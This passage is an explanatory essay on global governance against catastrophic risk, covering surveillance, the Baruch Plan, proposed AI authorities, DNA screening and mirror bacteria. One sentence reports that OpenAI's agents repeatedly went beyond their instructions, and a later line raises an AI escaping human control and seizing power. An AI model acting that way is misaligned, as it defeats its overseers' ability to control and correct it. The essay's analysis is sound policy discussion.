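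The argument about timing is convincing for treaties, which take years to negotiate, but less so for surveillance, since it would justify preparing for almost any danger someone could imagine. Aum Shinrikyo's failures also suggest that using a biological discovery takes much longer than reading about it.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a "high-tech panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI would analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer could question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system would blur intimate body parts and could hide people's faces unless they are needed for an investigation.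 Both AI and human supervisors would watch the officers.

He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. Whether this is correct depends on how we measure output:

| Year and measure | World output | Cost at $140 per person | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | About $88 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 1.2% |
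| 2019, purchasing-power parity | About $135 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026, market exchange rates | About $120 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2026, purchasing-power parity | About $215 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 0.5% |

Purchasing-power parity adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, so it suits the wages of local staff. Market exchange rates suit imported cameras and chips. The claim was true in 2019 on one measure and slightly wrong on the other.

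A bigger problem is that $140 is an assumption about future prices. Whether it would be enough depends largely on how often the AI raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person once in 1,000 days, there would be 8.3 million false alarms a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each could handle 48 in a shift, so about 170,000 officers would be needed each day. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, about 170 million officers would be needed, and $140 per person would pay each officer less than $7,000 a year, with nothing left for equipment.

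The system would also have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 8,300 such people worldwide. If all of them tried and the system had a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one would get through. That risk would be tolerable if each person could destroy only a city block, but not if any of them could destroy civilisation.

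Bostrom suggests safeguards against abuse, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. But he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, because he thinks they are well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that they are minor. He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build either.

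### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs to an international authority, on terms the Soviet Union refused. The offer grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department that March. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the advisers thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would spread these plants among countries so that no country would have them all if the system broke down.

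International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. If the authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant run by anyone else would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it. He warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time for debate. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan:

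| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Violations | International punishment without a veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

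The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed information about its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could still withdraw. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. According to OSTI's *International control*, American leaders also feared Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up their deterrent without adequate controls.

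Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that even some delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately considered his position on the veto "unrealistic". The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and by early 1947 it had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

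A better offer might not have succeeded either. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for several reasons, each enough on its own, including conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust. By mid-1946 the American government had given up on agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The veto probably mattered less than the dispute over it suggested, since the only real sanction against a great power was war.

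The Baruch Plan shows that governments may seriously consider a radical transfer of power when a new weapon frightens them. But fear may not be enough to make them agree to one, even a year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Proposals for an AI authority

Several researchers have proposed international bodies to control advanced AI. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect the most powerful systems. Three other proposals show how much such plans differ:

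| Proposal | What it would restrict | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multinational consortium (Jason Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023) | Only one shared laboratory could develop the most advanced AI | Monitoring of computing power | Each member enforces a moratorium on its own territory |
| Certification of countries (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) | AI development that falls below international standards | An international body audits national regulators | Members restrict trade with countries that fail |
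| A treaty led by the United States and China (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Tracking of chips and inspection of data centres | Penalties that could rise from sanctions to disabling another country's AI facilities |

The consortium resembles the Atomic Development Authority because any advanced project outside the shared laboratory would be a violation. The certification scheme resembles the ozone treaty, which also used trade restrictions to persuade countries to join.

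In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check what chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show what training had produced those weights. If an illegal training run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The method works only if inspectors know where all the chips are.

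Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so the authority would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research into better algorithms, as the 2025 treaty proposal does. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips. A few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research, so the authority might end up monitoring scientists.

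Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that private companies lead AI development and that AI already has great economic value. They note that its military benefits may never level off, whereas extra nuclear warheads add little once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Baruch Plan. It argues that giving up sovereignty over weapons is largely symbolic, and that agreements should make doing so politically easier. That underestimates the sacrifice for a country leading in AI, which would lose real income and military power if the authority stopped its largest projects.

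### No rival to learn from and nowhere to flee

When one country adopts a disastrous policy, people elsewhere can avoid it, and the country's own citizens can see alternatives. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who stayed could compare their lives with those of West Germans. Under a world government, people would have no other country to move to or compare with their own. Bostrom calls this a "single point of failure", since a group that captured the government might never allow anyone to try a different system.

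In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the Soviet Union and China became less repressive partly because new leaders replaced Stalin and Mao, and partly because freer countries were visibly richer. A world government would have no richer rival to be compared with, and new technology might help it choose loyal successors. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number never fell.

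AI could make a tyranny more durable. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might one day refuse to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a government with loyal AI forces would need far fewer human supporters. It could keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies of a stored, perfectly loyal model, so that their loyalty never weakened. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a world government's constitution could then last for an extremely long time. Such lock-in could preserve a well-meaning government's mistakes as well as a tyrant's wishes.

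Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system perfectly loyal, and OpenAI's agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions in 2026. But a tyranny might need only AI systems loyal enough to suppress a rebellion. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that a small group could also seize power if it alone had access to the most advanced AI. A single international laboratory would create such exclusive access.

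The laboratory's founders could require several governments to approve any use of its systems and spread its data centres across several countries, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed for nuclear plants. These measures would make a takeover harder, but each host country could seize the data centres on its territory and restart the race.

A global tyranny could arise even if countries stayed independent. If one country or company gained a decisive lead in AI, it might dominate the world without anyone's consent. The relevant danger of a global authority is therefore how much it would increase the existing risk of tyranny.

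### Emergency powers

Fear of extinction might lead to tyranny even if nobody intended it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to strengthen and conceal their power. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war also led to much greater secrecy and gave the president sole power to order a nuclear attack.

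Cremer and Kemp argue that measures such as emergency powers and mass surveillance often fail to make people safer. One study they cite found that natural disasters killed more people in countries whose governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, since those countries may have differed in other ways. They also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, although existing programmes are far less intrusive than a high-tech panopticon.

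A more serious objection is that the people who create the greatest dangers often control surveillance. The Soviet government, for instance, ran both the KGB and a huge biological weapons programme. A global authority could be in the same position if it kept a nuclear arsenal to deter cheats, an option Bostrom mentions.

Cremer and Kemp go too far when they call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", since he gives no overall verdict on them. But they are right that an aspiring autocrat could quote him selectively. They want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies against existential risk, which would make abuse harder but might be too slow for a danger that left only hours to act.

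In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence between groups, and hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. Republics try to avoid both by having their members restrain one another. The American constitution of 1787, for example, joined the states in a union that could keep the peace between them but divided the union's powers so that nobody could easily control it. For nuclear weapons, Deudney prefers that states bind one another through arms control rather than create a world state. The American example is only partly encouraging, since the union collapsed into civil war in 1861.

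### Could the attempt cause a war?

A country that refused to join a global authority might expect to lose its independence as the authority grew stronger, and fight while it still could. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar danger when one power is about to overtake another, because the country losing its lead may attack before that happens.

Supporters of international control have sometimes been willing to threaten war. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the punishments in Baruch's plan could have included an atomic attack. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom has also discussed pre-emptive strikes against countries that develop technologies capable of causing extinction.

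An authority that every great power joined voluntarily would carry much less risk of war. But a country might later leave, and forcing it to stay would bring that risk back.

### The trade-off in numbers

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how much added risk of tyranny a global authority could justify. Suppose that a good future has a value of 1 and an existential catastrophe has a value of 0, and that the authority would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that it would add a probability q of permanent tyranny, which would destroy 80% of the future's value.

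Without the authority, the expected value of the future is 0.90. With it, the expected value is 0.95 × (1 − 0.8q). The authority is worth having only if

0.95 × (1 − 0.8q) > 0.90, so q < 6.6%

If the authority prevented fewer catastrophes, it could justify less risk of tyranny. The next table gives the highest acceptable value of q for three levels of catastrophe risk, the last of which is Ord's estimate for a century:

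| Share of catastrophe risk prevented | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 1 in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

The acceptable risk also depends on how bad tyranny would be. If it were as bad as extinction, the limit would fall from 6.6% to 5.3%. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If tyranny were twice as bad as extinction, the limit would be 2.6%.

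The risk of war lowers the limit further. If setting up the authority carried a 2% chance of a war that ended in existential catastrophe, the highest acceptable value of q would fall from 6.6% to 4.2%. If that chance were above 5.3%, the authority would not be worth having even if it could never become a tyranny.

Caplan's guesses imply that having one country instead of many adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism, which is more than any limit in the table. But he was considering every kind of world government, including one that arose by conquest, and a government that lasted 1,000 years would not necessarily be permanent. A carefully limited authority might add far less risk, but the decision may depend on whether the added risk is 1% or 7%, and nobody can estimate the risk of tyranny that precisely.

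A narrower authority could be the better choice even if it prevented fewer catastrophes. Suppose a worldwide surveillance state halved the 10% risk of catastrophe but added a 5% risk of tyranny, and that tyranny would destroy 80% of the future's value. The expected value would be 0.95 × 0.96, or 0.912. If a body that inspected only AI data centres and nuclear plants cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter and added a 1% risk of tyranny, the expected value would be 0.925 × 0.992, or about 0.918.

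## What can reduce the danger without a global authority?

Governments, companies and scientists can reduce many of the dangers without a global authority. They can develop protective technologies before harmful ones, control the few suppliers of dangerous materials, and agree not to pursue the most dangerous research. These measures work best when a few failures do little harm, and they protect much less against a technology that one person or laboratory anywhere could use to cause a catastrophe.

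### Developing the protection first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom proposed the principle in 2002. It can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order of inventions still matters. Ideally, a vaccine exists before anyone can make the disease it prevents. If that is impossible, a vaccine that arrives two years later is better than one that arrives twenty years later.

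Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that people could in principle have invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans. If they had, far fewer people might have died in the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into advice for governments and research funders. They look for technologies that change the risk from other technologies, and Sandbrink and colleagues sort these into four categories:

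| Category | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Coal power |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture at a power station |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Flood barriers |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power |

Solar power shows that a deliberate effort can succeed. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Early support helped start this process, and solar power now competes with coal without anyone having to ban coal.

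### Telling protection from danger

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Such predictions have often been wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, but American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft.

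Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as the internet.

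Technology meant to protect people can still increase the danger, since missile shields can provoke a rival and vaccine research can help an attacker. Funders can therefore ask who else could use the results, and whether the technology would still help if an enemy had it too. Better ventilation passes this test easily because cleaner air would not make an enemy more dangerous.

### Defence that does not concentrate power

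Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of the principle called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants faster technological progress that favours defence, but also wants the technology to be decentralised and democratic. This rules out some measures that differential development would allow, such as universal surveillance. It allows technologies such as air filters and secure operating systems, which protect their owners without giving anyone control over other people.

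Buterin also thinks that good defences help people govern themselves. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer. According to Unchained, he argues that a decentralised society discourages attacks on others, which protects democracy.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that this approach relies on people choosing to build only defensive technology, and on later generations continuing to approve of that choice. Incentives may change the culture long before 2200. This is a strong objection to relying on goodwill alone, but it is weaker where defensive products sell well or governments pay for them.

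Coinlive reports that Buterin proposed legal liability for AI users and developers, and a worldwide "soft pause" in the use of industrial computing hardware, as well as decentralised defence against AI. The pause would need some of the international control that defensive acceleration is supposed to avoid.

### When attack and defence both grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that giving both attackers and defenders better tools can help at some levels of investment but not at others. They considered "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not.

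Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds and fixes D. Each flaw the attacker finds has a (N − D)/N chance of being one the defender missed, so the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D) / N

The table uses a program with 100 flaws and assumes that both sides find the same number:

| Flaws found by each side | Zero days for the attacker |
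|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, further improvement on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps along the border that an attacker can exploit, but a large enough army can defend all of it.

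They show that four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. The defender cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

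A shift towards defence does not always make states better off. In the model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a strong advantage, but they do worse when attack has a moderate advantage than when it has a large one. With a moderate advantage for attack, they spend heavily on deterrence and still fight large wars, whereas a large advantage tends to make wars shorter and smaller. This is a useful warning about conventional war, but it is of little use for judging weapons that could kill billions of people in a short war.

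### Software: finding flaws is easier than fixing them

AI has made both attackers and defenders better at finding software flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and fixed 43. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its AI to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded.

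In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected companies and software maintainers before any general release, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This is an example of differential development. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But most of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the project.

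In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model, every flaw the defender finds gets fixed. If both sides find 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker is left with about 9 usable ones, but that rises to about 50 if the defender fixes only half of those it finds. Many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody updates, so they could become less safe even as new software improves. Developers also keep adding new flaws. However, if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

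### Pandemics: stopping the spread

Garfinkel and Dafoe mention attacks with pathogens only as a subject for future work, but their conditions suggest that such attacks would be harder to defend against than software attacks. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers in a day. After scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus, the first vaccine to complete large trials took nearly 11 months to reach approval, which was extraordinarily fast.

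General defences, such as air filters and masks, can stop an outbreak without blocking all transmission. If each infected person infects three others, cleaner air that halves transmission reduces the number to 1.5. Masks that cut the remaining transmission by 40% reduce it to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. But if each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures would only reduce the number to three, and the disease would keep spreading.

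The recent evidence is mixed. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but they left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines for later negotiation. In August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which developers can adapt quickly. The next month, researchers in California reported the first working viruses with genomes designed by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria and might help treat resistant infections, but the work shows that design tools are improving at a time when the United States has cut funding for some defences.

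### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop dangerous orders. It is a narrow point of supply, like the factories that make AI chips. A company that screens orders does two things:

1. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to place the order.
2. It compares the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If they match, an expert reviews the order and may refuse it or contact the authorities.

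The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, have agreed on common screening rules. They hold an estimated 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but an attacker can look for a company outside the group, so screening may not stop 80% of attackers.

Even companies that screen can miss dangerous orders. In a test that American researchers ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that screening software missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Before publishing, the team worked privately with suppliers to improve the software. It then caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, though not all companies had installed the update.

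Screening would be much stronger if suppliers told one another about the orders they refuse. Suppose that each of ten suppliers has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous order. If they decide independently, someone who tries all ten has a 65% chance of success. If one refusal alerted the other suppliers and they all refused too, the chance would be 10%.

The law on screening orders for synthetic DNA is weaker than the technology. A 2024 American policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and in early 2026 two American senators introduced a bill to require it.

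Laboratories with their own DNA-making machines could bypass the companies that sell DNA. Manufacturers can build screening into these machines, but Bostrom would prefer a few closely monitored companies to provide DNA as a service. That would make screening easier but also give those companies more power and slow some harmless research.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed components, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed.

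The scientists gave three main reasons for concern:

- Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria in people, animals and plants.
- The viruses and many of the microbes that normally kill bacteria might be unable to attack them.
- If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread through the environment and be impossible to remove.

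Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade and a lot of money. It is uncertain how well one would survive in nature, since it could not use many ordinary nutrients. But the only direct test would be to create one, which the scientists warned against.

Some of the scientists had wanted to create mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, stopped her work towards one after learning about the risks. The group asked funders not to support mirror-cell projects but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these cannot reproduce and might make long-lasting medicines. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that people should not confuse that research with creating mirror organisms, a far more distant prospect.

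Researchers discussed possible limits on work towards mirror organisms at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and some funders have said they will not support such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Governments have done less, and UNESCO's recommendation is not legally binding.

Mirror bacteria are a favourable case for restraint. According to Sandberg, bans tend to work when few people want a technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when a single body makes the decisions. Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Mirror bacteria have little obvious value, and no industry depends on them, but restraint will become harder if advances in biology make them cheap to create.

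### Many authorities without a single head

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage resources that anyone could overuse, such as pastures, fisheries and groundwater. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had protected such resources for centuries without relying on private ownership or a strong government. Many economists had thought that one or the other was necessary. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed people to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter.

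Successful communities usually had clear rules about who could use the resource, made the rules themselves, watched one another, and punished a first offence lightly. Ostrom also described failures, including fisheries where too many boats entered and nobody could enforce a limit. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that they largely supported her account of what makes such arrangements last.

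Larger problems need "polycentric" governance, in which many overlapping bodies make and enforce rules with no single authority over them. In southern California, water users, local agencies and courts worked together to limit pumping from several groundwater basins. If one body failed, others could still act, and each could learn from its neighbours' experiments.

Control of dangerous biology could work in a similar way. Funders can refuse money, universities can inspect laboratories, DNA companies can reject orders, insurers can demand precautions, and governments can prosecute. The Montreal Protocol suggests that countries can also cooperate worldwide when the incentives are right. But a hidden laboratory is much harder to see than the cows of Ostrom's villagers. A released pathogen might also do irreversible harm, whereas a pasture could recover from a few cheats.

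### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described a problem that can arise even when everyone means well. Suppose that ten laboratories can each publish a dangerous discovery. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

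1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

They call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. The table shows how the risk changes with the number of actors and the chance that each makes the mistake:

| Number of actors | 5% chance each | 0.5% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

A warning that makes each of ten actors ten times less likely to err is very valuable. But if the number of capable actors then grows to 100, almost all the benefit disappears.

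Consultation also reduces the risk. If laboratories published only if at least two of the ten had independently judged it worthwhile, the risk would fall from 40% to about 9%. But the rule works only if everyone follows it, and it would not stop a member of the apocalyptic residual, who wants to cause harm.

Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage for protective projects, because a project can go ahead if just one funder sees its value. If each of ten funders independently has only a 20% chance of recognising that a new air filter is worth developing, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 89%.

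The different measures therefore respond very differently when one actor does not cooperate:

| Measure | Effect of one actor who does not cooperate |
|---|---|
| Developing protective technology | Small, because others can still develop it |
| Screening DNA orders | Potentially large, because dangerous customers can go to that supplier |
| Not creating mirror bacteria | Potentially catastrophic, but few laboratories could make them soon |
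| Managing a shared resource | Usually small, because the resource can recover |

### Dangers that remain

Measures short of a global authority protect least against a pathogen that one person could make with ordinary equipment and that could spread despite general defences. DNA screening would not catch someone who didn't need to order anything suspicious, and a person who wanted to kill would not exercise voluntary restraint.

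Advanced AI could create a similar gap. AI safety research is a protective technology, and one company can share its methods with all the others. But if an AI system could escape human control and take power, a single developer that ignored those methods might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear war also remains possible, because no group of scientists or companies can make the governments that have nuclear weapons disarm.

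Faster progress could widen all these gaps. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI might write software patches fast enough to keep up, but it could not install new ventilation in millions of buildings as easily.
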